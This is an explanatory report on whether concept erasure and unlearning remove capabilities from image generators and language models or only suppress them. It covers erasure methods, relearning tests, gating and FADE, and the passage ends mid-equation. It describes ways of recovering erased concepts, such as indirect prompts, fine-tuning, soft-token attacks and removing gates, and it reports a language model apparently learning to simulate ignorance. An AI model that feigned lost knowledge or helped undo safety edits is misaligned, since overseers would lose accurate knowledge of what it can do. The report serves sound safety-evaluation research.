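# Image generators as model organisms for whether safety training removes or suppresses capabilities

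## How image generators and language models are built and made safe

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. These models learn from very large collections of captioned images from the internet, including pornography and the work of living artists, and can then imitate much of what was in them. Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen object, style, person or kind of content, which researchers call the target concept. The model is called the base model before the edit and the erased model after it.

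Vincent van Gogh's style is a common target for erasure. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) erased it from the openly available generator Stable Diffusion in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, and it is still a test case in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026). When a user asks an erased model for a landscape in Van Gogh's style, it usually produces a plain landscape that keeps the subject and layout but lacks his brushwork. Gandikota and colleagues interpreted this as permanent removal, but nobody can tell from the picture alone whether the model has lost the ability to paint like Van Gogh or still has it and no longer uses it.

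Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that an image generator also returns a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters, so a coherent landscape fits both explanations. They also had a base model run the first 5 of 50 steps of generating a Van Gogh-style image, then passed the unfinished image to a model from which that style had been erased. The second model completed it in Van Gogh's style. This suggests that the ability survived but doesn't prove it, because the unfinished image may already have carried some of the style.

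The same doubt applies to safety training in general, meaning any change developers make to a trained model to stop it producing unwanted content. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a poison may still hold the recipe in its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Checking whether it does can require a chemist, whereas almost anyone can recognise a Van Gogh. This raises the question of whether image generators are better than language models for studying what safety training does to an ability. In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study because it is easy to breed and examine and because they expect some of the results to hold for other species. AI safety researchers use the term for a simpler system that is easy to study and that they expect to teach them something about another one. Whether image generators are good model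 organisms depends partly on how they work.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. It works on latents, which are compressed forms of images, and this saves a great deal of computation. An encoder network compresses each training picture, and a matching decoder can restore it with little visible loss. According to the developers' notes, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder reduces height and width by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers at each position. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers.

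"Diffusion" refers to noise. During training, a program takes the latent x₀ of a captioned picture, draws random noise n, and mixes them:

x = a·x₀ + s·n, with a² + s² = 1

The mixture x varies from nearly clean to nearly pure noise. A large network, the denoiser, receives x, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate e of the noise. Training adjusts its weights to keep the average squared error ‖n − e‖² small. For a single entry of the latent with x₀ = 1.0, n = 0.5, a = 0.8 and s = 0.6, the denoiser receives 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If it correctly estimates the noise as 0.5, the original value can be recovered as (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.0. Although this objective does not refer to painters, the network can remove noise well from pictures captioned "Van Gogh" only if its weights come to reflect what those pictures look like. This is the ability at issue in concept erasure.

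To make a new picture, the sampling program starts from pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and the denoiser runs again on the result, typically a few dozen times. A single pass would give a blurred picture, because a very noisy input is compatible with a huge number of pictures and the best single estimate is an average of them. Broad layout emerges in the early steps and detail in the later ones, after which the decoder turns the latent into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a single image is weak evidence about what a model can do. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) generated 500 images for each concept they tested.

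### How the prompt acts on the picture

A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into a list of vectors for the denoiser, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. The first Stable Diffusion models use an encoder called CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. Their developers kept CLIP's weights fixed while training the denoiser.

The vectors enter the denoiser through layers of cross-attention. At each location in the developing image, the layer computes a query, a vector that stands for what is forming there. From each text vector it computes a key and a value. It then compares queries with keys and uses the match to decide how much of each value to pass on:

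Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one. So a location where a sky is forming can draw heavily on the word "sky" and hardly at all on "wheat".

This architecture affects erasure because the link from a word to a concept and the ability to draw that concept are stored partly in different weights. Gandikota and colleagues compared two generated pictures of cars, one from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the word was present, while other layers contributed either way. When they retrained only the cross-attention weights to erase Van Gogh's style, it disappeared mainly where the prompt named him. Retraining the other weights also removed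 traces of it from pictures in other artists' styles. An edit can therefore stop a style from appearing by breaking the link between the name and the style, while leaving much of the ability to draw it intact.

### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser that simply uses the caption tends to follow it loosely. Almost all Stable Diffusion pictures therefore depend on a further trick, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the program blanks out the caption at random, for 10% of examples in the case of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without. When making a picture, the sampling program runs the network both ways at every step and exaggerates the difference:

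e = e(x, no prompt) + w[e(x, prompt) − e(x, no prompt)]

The number w is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one entry of the latent the estimate is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At w = 1 the formula returns 0.30, the ordinary prompted estimate. At w = 7.5, the value in CompVis' sample code, it returns 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. Pictures then match the prompt more closely, at some cost in variety. (Ho and Salimans write the formula slightly differently, and their w is one less than the w here.)

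Guidance also helps explain the plain landscape. According to Bui and colleagues, erasure methods commonly train the model to treat the target concept like a generic one, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. If an edit lowers the prompted estimate in the example from 0.30 to 0.20, it matches the unprompted estimate, and no guidance scale can bring the concept back: 0.20 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.20. In a longer prompt, the remaining words still have their effect, so the model produces a landscape without Van Gogh's style. A network that had actually lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh could produce the same numbers.

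### Keeping unwanted pictures out

Developers also have alternatives to concept erasure. Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes a classifier included with the software that removed undesired outputs. Because the code is public, users can switch this filter off. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers instead removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor), according to Gandikota and colleagues. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector still flagged 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

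Retraining a model to get that result takes a lot of computation, and it has to be repeated whenever someone finds another problem. Gandikota and colleagues' edit, by comparison, needed 1,000 training steps on one example at a time. Concept erasure is appealing largely because it requires so little training, but that is also a reason to be suspicious of it, since such a brief intervention may not undo what a very long training run put in place.

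### Language models

A language model usually works on text from left to right. In pretraining it receives enormous amounts of text, split into small pieces called tokens, and training adjusts its weights so that it assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. To write, it produces a token, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe most frontier systems as autoregressive, but DiffusionGemma, the Google DeepMind model they study, starts with a block of random tokens and refines the whole block over repeated denoising steps. Denoising is therefore no longer limited to image generators.

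Pretraining leaves a model able to continue all kinds of text, including harmful text. In refusal training, developers train the model further on requests it should turn down, each paired with a suitable refusal. They often add reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. They also include harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too much. The training signal depends only on how the model responds to requests, so it doesn't directly reward the loss of the underlying knowledge.

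Unlearning has the more ambitious aim of undoing what a model learned from chosen data or about a chosen subject. A typical method lowers the probability of text on that subject, or scrambles the model's internal processing of it, while further training on ordinary text preserves the model's other abilities. Concept erasure resembles unlearning in this respect, and the terms are used loosely. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training examples and distinguish it from concept erasure, whereas Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, call erasure methods unlearning techniques.

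A reader can tell from a refusal that safety training has had an effect. The effect is harder to notice after concept erasure or unlearning, because the image generator still returns a picture for every prompt and the language model may return fluent but wrong text.

### Tools for changing a model and looking inside

Fine-tuning means training a model further after its original training, usually on much less data. Refusal training is fine-tuning, and so are many methods of unlearning and concept erasure. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources that fine-tuning needs. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix as a correction. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-4 correction has 6,144 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824, about 1% as many.

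Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, so unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next. If a model still represents Van Gogh internally while its pictures show no sign of him, the activations are the natural place to look. They are hard to interpret directly because each number usually helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and can approximately reconstruct the original numbers from them. Researchers can often match a feature to something recognisable, such as an object or a style, and then observe it, strengthen it or weaken it.

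### The image models that recur

Three image generators appear often in this research. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) dates the public release of Stable Diffusion to 22 August 2022, when Stability AI recommended version 1.4. Its denoiser is a U-Net, a network that repeatedly shrinks its working copy of the image and then enlarges it again. SDXL, a larger successor with a second text encoder, followed in 2023. The table takes the sizes of both models from *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). The third generator, FLUX.1, comes from Black Forest Labs (2024), a company whose team includes creators of Stable Diffusion.

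| Model | Released | Age in December 2026 | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | August 2022 | over 4 years | U-Net, 860 million weights |
| SDXL | July 2023 | over 3 years | U-Net, 2.6 billion weights |
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | over 2 years | transformer, 12 billion weights |

FLUX differs in architecture and training as well as size. It has a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and processes text and image together in shared attention layers, so it lacks the separate cross-attention layers that many erasure methods edit. It is trained with rectified flow, a newer scheme that *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes as replacing random denoising with a deterministic path from noise to image. The openly available "dev" version is also guidance-distilled, meaning its developers trained it to imitate guided output directly instead of combining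 two estimates at every step.

Most erasure studies still use the oldest of the three. Mansi and colleagues' benchmark, from September 2026, covers twelve methods, eleven on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one on a variant of it, and leaves SDXL to future work. Using one model makes methods easier to compare, and a small model takes little compute to edit. But results may not transfer, even between image generators. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports results for one method on five models. The erasure rate, averaged over six concepts, was 96.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 93.2% on FLUX, but only 74.6% on SDXL.

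## What removal, suppression and gating mean

An erasure rate is the share of pictures in which a detector, usually a classifier or a vision-language model, no longer finds the target concept. If the concept is Van Gogh's style, a high rate is consistent with either removal or suppression. Removal means the model has lost the ability to paint in that style and has no advantage over a model that never learned it. Suppression means the model still has the ability but doesn't show it under ordinary prompts. Gating is a form of suppression in which a separable part of the model, or a condition on the input, determines whether the model uses the ability. For example, a program that deletes the word "Gogh" from every prompt before it reaches an unmodified generator is a crude gate.

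Published definitions differ, and under some of them concept erasure counts as suppression whatever tests of the model show. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines removal as taking chosen examples out of the training data and training a new model on the rest. In its terms, nearly everything developers do to a finished generator to make some output less likely is output suppression, whether they change the weights or put a filter around the model. Nobody can remove Spiderman from an image generator under this definition, because Spiderman is a pattern the model learned from many pictures, and no single entry in the dataset contains it.

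*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of unlearning in language models, sorts methods by what their designers intended. Its main example of a method intended to remove knowledge is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to raise the model's error on the unwanted text. The review then presents evidence that gradient ascent mostly suppresses that knowledge, so the designers' intention is a poor guide to the result.

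*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) grades the result of unlearning on three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the unwanted content under standard prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces of that content are weaker, but partial recovery may still be possible. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the data, and none of the surveyed methods achieves this. For image generators, Lu and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms. Guidance-based avoidance redirects the effect of the prompt and leaves the concept in the model, while destruction-based removal lowers the model's likelihood of generating the concept and may also make it worse at generating similar concepts.

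### How a gate works

Ren and colleagues describe a language-model method with an explicit gate. It leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trained module at one layer:

h_new = h + g(h) φ(h)

Here h is the layer's activations, φ(h) is a correction that pushes them away from the unwanted answer, and g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the correction. Suppose one activation is 2.0 and the correction is −1.8. On a forbidden subject, g might be 0.98, which lowers the activation to about 0.24. On other subjects, g might be 0.01, which leaves it at about 1.98. Anyone who can set g to zero can restore the original model.

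Training can also produce something like a gate that nobody designed. Ren and colleagues report an experiment with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors that researchers use to test unlearning. Some questions were about authors the model had to forget, some were about authors it was meant to keep, and some were new to it. All came from the same source, so one would expect the model to represent them similarly. After gradient ascent, the questions about forgotten authors formed a cluster far from the other two groups, which stayed close together. If the model had lost its knowledge of those authors, it should have represented the questions about them like the questions it had never seen. The model also did worse on an ordinary question when the researchers put a forbidden one next to it. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forbidden text acts as a signal to simulate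 ignorance.

Similarly, an edit to an image generator may leave guidance with no effect of the prompt to amplify, but only when the prompt contains Van Gogh's name. The result then depends on the name. This is gating only if researchers can find the part of the model that responds to the name and switch off that part alone.

### Four criteria for removal

Researchers judge removal by at least four criteria:

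- Output: the model does not produce the target concept under ordinary prompts.
- Activations: no trace of the concept remains inside the model.
- Recovery: nobody can bring the concept back cheaply.
- Retain-only: the model behaves like one trained from scratch on the same data without the unwanted part.

The output criterion is the easiest to apply, but its result depends on which prompts count as ordinary. In an example from *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a model edited to erase "Van Gogh Style" still painted in that style when given the prompt "A painting of starry night", which a user could write without trying to get around the edit. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, found a similar weakness in a method called MACE, whose erasure score for objects fell from 98.6 when prompts named the object to 70.5 when they described it at length. Two other methods scored better on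 indirect prompts than on names, but *EMMA* attributes this to the base model, which already interpreted the indirect prompts poorly. An erasure score should therefore be read alongside the base model's score on the same prompts.

Examining activations partly avoids the choice of prompts. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) define deletion in an image classifier as the complete removal of class-specific representations from all layers, and suppression as hiding them at the output while they survive in intermediate layers. This definition conflicts with the retain-only criterion. When they trained a pretrained model further on data without the class to be forgotten, it still failed their test, because pretraining had already supplied the relevant features. They conclude that such retraining isn't enough, but one could equally conclude that the definition is too strict,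 or that "never saw the class" has to cover pretraining as well.

It is also unclear what counts as a trace of one concept when concepts overlap. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that horses, ponies and donkeys occupy overlapping regions of an image generator's activations, whereas castles are well separated from them. An edit could therefore remove everything related to castles with little other harm, but removing everything related to horses would also remove part of the model's representation of donkeys.

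Researchers usually apply the recovery criterion through relearning, in which they train the model further and observe how quickly the ability returns. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines relearn time as the number of epochs, or passes through the forgotten data, that the model needs to regain its original accuracy. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) instead trains a copy of the model on the forgotten data for a fixed five epochs. Some earlier studies measured the time in seconds, but *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) argues that this offers little insight into how the model relearns.

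The larger difficulty is that a short relearning time means nothing without a comparison. Some things are quick to learn for a model that has never met them. The Anamnesis Index, which *CovarNav* (2023) uses alongside accuracy, deals with this by dividing one time by another:

index = relearning time of the unlearned model / learning time of a model trained without the forgotten data

A value of 1 is ideal. Values far below 1 suggest that information remains, and values well above 1 suggest that unlearning altered the model so much that the change is noticeable.

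### Recovery cost in an invented example

In a hypothetical test of whether an edit removed a painter's style, researchers fine-tune the edited model on ten of the painter's pictures. They do the same, with identical settings, to a model that was never trained on the painter's work. For each model, they count the training steps until a detector finds the style in 80 of 100 test images.

| Invented case | Steps, erased model | Steps, never-trained model | Ratio |
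|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style, edit A | 40 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Unusual style, edit B | 380 | 400 | 0.95 |
| Unusual style, edit C | 1,000 | 400 | 2.50 |
| Common style, edit A | 45 | 50 | 0.90 |

Edit A left most of the unusual style in place, since the erased model needed only a tenth as much training as the never-trained model to produce it again. With edit B, the erased model had almost no head start. If repeated runs of the never-trained model took between 340 and 470 steps, there would be no reason to think the erased model had any head start.

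Edit C is harder to interpret because the erased model learns the style more slowly than a model that starts from nothing. The edit has either damaged the model or blocked this particular style. If it blocked the style, the ability may still be intact, and a different recovery test might get around the block. A ratio above 1 is therefore weaker evidence of removal than it seems.

The common style took 45 steps to come back, and the model never trained on it needed just 50 to learn it, perhaps because the style resembles several others that it had learned. Without that comparison, the 45 steps would look alarming. A model can thus appear to "relearn" a style from ten pictures although it never saw it before. Similarly, a generator trained on photographs has picked up painters' styles from a few examples.

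The ratio also depends on the threshold. Suppose the model erased with edit A shows the unusual style in 20 of 100 images after 5 training steps, and the never-trained model does so after 150. The ratio at that threshold is 0.03. If the two models reach 95 of 100 after 300 and 600 steps, the ratio at that higher threshold is 0.5. Plotting the success rate against training steps for both models is more informative than any single ratio.

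Recovery through the input needs the same control. Ren and colleagues discuss soft-token attacks, which adjust the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model instead of choosing words. These attacks can make a language model produce text it has never seen, because the attack itself supplies the information. Success on an unlearned model therefore does not show what the model had kept.

### Horses, donkeys and half a Van Gogh

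Suppose a developer erases "horse" from an image generator, and a user then asks for a jockey on a tall, sleek donkey with short ears. The model returns something that any detector would label a horse. The output criterion gives no clear answer, because people can disagree about whether the prompt is ordinary. The model fails the activation criterion because the activations for donkeys and horses overlap so much, and it fails the recovery criterion because one sentence brought the horse back. But it may well pass the retain-only test, because a model trained on donkeys, zebras and riders, but no horses, might produce the same picture.

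The retain-only verdict seems the most sensible. The developer decided to keep donkeys and jockeys, and if those are enough for the model to generate a horse, generating one doesn't show that the edit left something behind. But it is unclear what the retain-only model's training data should contain, because most photographs of jockeys also show horses. Dropping every picture with "horse" in its caption would leave many horses in the data, while dropping every jockey, saddle and racecourse would remove far more than anyone wanted to lose.

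Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem about Spiderman. A developer who removes all the copyrighted images may still leave pictures of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, while one who removes comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue removes too much. Their real example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images. Its training data include no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do include personal photographs, such as those from visits to Disney World, and the model generates a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted with the name. A concept therefore has many possible retain-only models, one for each choice of which images to remove, and an edit can match one of them but not another.

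A concept can also be partly removed. Suppose two models have had Van Gogh's style erased, and a style detector gives both an average score of 30 out of 100. One produces a convincing Van Gogh in 30 pictures out of 100 and a plain landscape in the rest. The other puts a faint swirl in every sky and never does better than that. The first has clearly kept the whole ability but uses it unreliably, while the second may have lost much of it. The average score doesn't show this difference, so it helps to look at each model's best pictures as well.

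Intermediate cases are also useful for checking a test, if we know how close each one is to full removal. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) made such cases by blending the weights of a language model trained on certain facts with those of a model trained without them. As the share of the second model grew, their test for leftover knowledge accepted the blends more often, as it should.

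### Measuring the distance to a retain-only model

Ren and colleagues state the retain-only criterion formally by comparing output distributions, the probabilities a model gives to all its possible outputs. If p* is the distribution of the model retrained without the forgotten data, unlearning should find the available model whose distribution is closest to p*. The goal isn't zero performance on the forgotten data, because a classifier that has forgotten one person's photographs of dogs should still recognise most of them as dogs, as it would if it had never seen them. *Learning with Unlearning* therefore warns against blindly minimising accuracy on the forgotten data, and uses the gap from the retrained model as its main measure.

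Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, apply the idea to both language models and image generators. Their measure is called FADE, for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence. Let p_r be the distribution of the retain-only model, p_u that of the unlearned model, c a prompt and x an output:

FADE = E over x from p_r [log p_r(x|c) / p_u(x|c)] + E over x from p_u [log p_u(x|c) / p_r(x|c)]

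E stands for an average. The first term takes outputs from the retain-only model and measures how much less probable they are under the unlearned model. The second does the reverse, so it increases when the unlearned model adds odd outputs of its own. In a hypothetical case with two possible outputs, the retain-only model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the unlearned model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The first term is then 0.75 and the second is 0.55, so FADE is 1.30. If the models agreed exactly, FADE would be zero.

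Language models provide the probabilities directly, but for a diffusion model the exact probability of a picture is too expensive to compute. Cho and colleagues use denoising errors in its place. They take a picture from one model, add known noise n, and let both denoisers estimate it. With e_u for the unlearned model's estimate and e_r for the retain-only model's, the first term becomes approximately

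E [ Σ γ_t ( ‖n − e_u‖² − ‖n − e_r‖² ) ]

The sum runs over noise levels t, each weighted by γ_t. A model that assigns a picture a higher probability generally removes noise from it more accurately, so the difference in error approximates the difference in log-probability. The approximation assumes the training objective differs from the true log-probability by a similar amount in both models. Cho and colleagues used 100 noise levels. Because sampling error can make an estimate negative, they took the absolute value of each term before adding them.

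Cho and colleagues first tested language models with forget quality, TOFU's own score. It compares how the unlearned model and a model trained only on the retained data rate a correct answer against wrong ones. The score is the logarithm of a p-value, so 0 is best and more negative scores are worse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, then used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of it, which improved forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03. However, TOFU calculates the score with paraphrased answers, and with the original wording it was −31.05. Despite the improved score, the unlearned model still reproduced original answers in full when asked, including the detail that one invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

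FADE samples 100 answers from each model for every question, so it doesn't need a prepared list. All five unlearning methods left models that differed from retain-only models far more than retain-only models differ from one another. When asked for the profession of another invented author's father, retain-only models gave plausible guesses such as dermatologist or photographer. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives" over and over. A different method produced the reply "My understanding doesn't cover that subject", which also counts against it, because a model never trained on the author would be unlikely to give that reply.

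The image experiments used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of single objects in 50 artistic styles. The usual score, unlearning accuracy, is the share of pictures that a classifier does not assign to the erased style. These are the results for Van Gogh, where ESD is the method of Gandikota and colleagues:

| Model | Unlearning accuracy | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 108.2 |
| Another retain-only model | 99% | 1.92 |
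| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

The results for Monet and Picasso were similar. Across the three painters, ESD and EDiff had unlearning accuracies of 98 to 100% and FADE values from 176 to 342, compared with 0.27 to 1.92 between retain-only models. The pictures help explain the gap. When asked for Van Gogh, retain-only models painted in a consistent wrong style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, whatever random seed they were trained with. ESD and EDiff produced pictures with hardly any style. Cho and colleagues point out that this absence reveals the edit to anyone who compares requests for different painters.

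These results show that the erased models differ from retain-only models, but not that Van Gogh's style survived. FADE adds up every kind of difference, whether from a surviving ability, a blank style or a broken model. SalUn's model still painted recognisable Van Goghs in about three-quarters of its pictures and ESD's painted none, yet their FADE values are almost the same. The untouched base model has a lower value than any of the erased ones. General damage may account for part of that gap, since accuracy on the other styles was 72% after ESD, against 93% for the retain-only model.

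The retain-only models may also be an imperfect baseline. The base model was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which could already imitate Van Gogh before any training on UnlearnCanvas. If the retain-only models also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, as a matched comparison would require, they lacked only the benchmark's examples of his style. The wavy backgrounds might then come partly from the generator's earlier training on Van Gogh's work. TOFU is less exposed to this problem because it uses fictional authors.

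### When the retain-only model fails its own test

Yang and Yeung tested the standard under tighter control, though only in language models. They further trained nine small models, with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights, on two sets of made-up facts, one to forget and one to keep. They made each reference model by repeating the training with only the facts to keep. The experiments covered 45 combinations of model and random seed and produced 820 unlearned models to judge.

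When Yang and Yeung retrained the retain-only reference model with the same recipe, its scores on individual facts typically moved by up to 0.93 nats (natural-log units), a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In the noisiest family of models, the figure was 2.92 nats, a factor of more than 18. An unlearned model can therefore match a retain-only model only to within the variation between retraining runs.

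They also found that a close match can be misleading. Some unlearned models looked adequate when the comparison used the same phrasings as training, but on new paraphrases of the forgotten facts they scored 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned. A lower score means the model assigned the text a higher probability, so these models had kept knowledge that the familiar wording did not reveal.

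Yang and Yeung then tried to certify unlearning with fixed thresholds for leftover knowledge, damage to the other facts, and the drift that remains after a model relearns the forgotten facts. These thresholds were too strict. The retrained reference passed all of them in only 1 of 45 cases, and even the model from before unlearning, which had every fact it was meant to keep, failed the threshold for kept facts in 41 cases. When Yang and Yeung set new thresholds from the reference's own scores and the variation between retraining runs, 38 of the 820 unlearned models passed. Of these, 29 belonged to the family whose retraining runs varied most, where the tolerance was widest.

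Yang and Yeung built two models as challenges that are clean examples of suppression and gating. For suppression, they subtracted a fixed amount from the model's scores for the words of the forbidden answers and changed nothing else. The model still had all the knowledge, but in 12 of 45 cases it passed every test that only runs the model and examines its outputs. Yang and Yeung note that relearning would expose it immediately. For gating, a router sent any question that named a forbidden subject to the original model, which had never learned the facts, and all other questions to the further-trained one. Their screening test caught the router in 35 cases and missed it in 10. It caught the router because answers from the two models were slightly inconsistent with each other.

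Certification is harder still without a reference model, and sometimes impossible. The same test results can occur whether the forgotten fact was independent of the remaining data, leaving a retrained model with no information about it, or could be inferred from that data. The right amount of forgetting differs between the two cases, but any rule based on those results must give the same verdict in both. TOFU is a case of the second kind because its answers follow a recognisable pattern. A model retrained without the forgotten authors had a surprisal of roughly 0.5 to 2 nats on the correct answers about them, compared with about 8 on unfamiliar questions, so the test rejected every unlearned model it was given. The horse poses a similar problem, since images of donkeys and jockeys may supply most of what a model needs to draw one.

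### An image generator that never saw unsafe pictures

Retain-only models are rare because they are expensive to train, but Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained a set of them for unsafe images in *No Safe Dose* (2026). They trained the same 1.2-billion-weight architecture on about 8 million pictures each time and varied the share of unsafe pictures from 0 to 9.6%. They then gave each model 9,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 harmless ones.

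| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe images, all prompts | Unsafe images, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% |

The models are indistinguishable on harmless prompts, so a test that used only those would not have separated the most contaminated model from the clean one. On the full set of prompts, training on unsafe data clearly increased unsafe output, but the model trained without any still produced unsafe images for about one prompt in six.

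The text encoder, which another developer had trained on web data and which stayed fixed, explains part of this. The clean model's rate of unsafe images was 14.7% with an ordinary CLIP encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version trained to unlearn unsafe content. Filtering the pictures did not change the encoder's associations. The filter was also a classifier, so any unsafe pictures it missed stayed in the data. Detectors also disagree about what is unsafe, and four of them gave rates between 9.2% and 19.3% on the clean model's images. Nudity and sexual content rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training pictures, while hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation with it. This makes sense if a model can assemble a hateful scene from harmless parts but must have seen nudity to depict it well.

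Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the clean model on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which their classifier had labelled unsafe. Its rate of unsafe images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, roughly the level of the model trained on 5% unsafe data. They suggest that the fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic. Whatever the cause, the increase wasn't a suppressed ability returning, because this model had no unsafe training pictures to forget. So if an erased model produces more unsafe images after fine-tuning on harmless ones, researchers can't conclude that a suppressed ability has returned unless they compare it with a model that never had the ability and was fine-tuned the same way.

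### Whether safety requires equivalence

Behavioural equivalence is in some respects a strange goal for safety training. FADE penalises a chatbot for declining to answer and an image generator for leaving out the style, though developers often want both behaviours. A model never trained on a dangerous procedure might confidently invent one, and there is little obvious reason for a safe model to do the same. The standard makes more sense for privacy, where a noticeable gap in a model's knowledge can reveal that someone asked for their data to be deleted.

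The retain-only standard can also be too weak. CommonCanvas still draws Mickey Mouse, and Friedrich and colleagues' clean model still produces unsafe pictures. If an edit cut that model's rate of unsafe pictures from 16.6% to 5%, users would be safer, but the model would be further from the standard.

How much a model needs to forget depends on the threat. Shankar and colleagues consider behavioural suppression enough against people who try to extract copyrighted text through ordinary access, but call for true forgetting of hazardous knowledge and planted backdoors. Ren and colleagues also accept suppression when a model only has to behave well under expected use. Once a developer publishes the weights, as with Stable Diffusion, it can do little to keep people to expected use, because anyone can train the model further or remove a gate.

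In this report, removal means that the erased model gives people no head start in getting the concept back. Safety requires this, but it doesn't require the erased model to behave like one that never learned the concept. A model could refuse requests for Van Gogh, or produce a plain landscape every time, and still meet the condition. Testing for removal still requires a model that never learned the concept, to show how long it takes to learn from scratch. For Van Gogh and Stable Diffusion, that would mean retraining the generator without his paintings and without all the photographs of posters, mugs and museum walls that reproduce them.

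## What concept erasure changes in an image generator

Erasure methods differ in which weights they change and how those weights are meant to behave afterwards. Some leave unchanged most of the weights that generate the image.

### Changing what the name does

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method with which Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style. It uses two copies of the denoiser, one of which stays frozen and supplies training targets for the other. If e₀ is the frozen copy's noise estimate and c is the name of the target concept, the edited copy learns to output

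e(x, c) = e₀(x, no prompt) − η[e₀(x, c) − e₀(x, no prompt)]

The bracketed term is the name's effect on the estimate, and η sets how strongly the edit reverses it. In the earlier guidance example, the estimate was 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, so with η = 1, ESD's target for the prompted estimate is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Guidance at w = 7.5 then gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 in the base model. An ESD model that matched this target exactly would therefore steer away from Van Gogh whenever a prompt named him.

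The formula comes from the broader goal of making each picture less likely the more strongly the base model associates it with the concept. But the training objective covers only the model's estimate when prompted with c, not its unprompted estimate. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, ESD-u changes only weights outside those layers, and neither changes the text encoder or the decoder. ESD needs no outside pictures, because the edited copy generates the half-finished pictures used in training and the frozen copy's knowledge of Van Gogh supplies the direction to avoid.

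Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training altogether. Their method, UCE, replaces the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. For each matrix, it finds the new version W that minimises

Σ over E ‖Wc − v\*‖² + Σ over P ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

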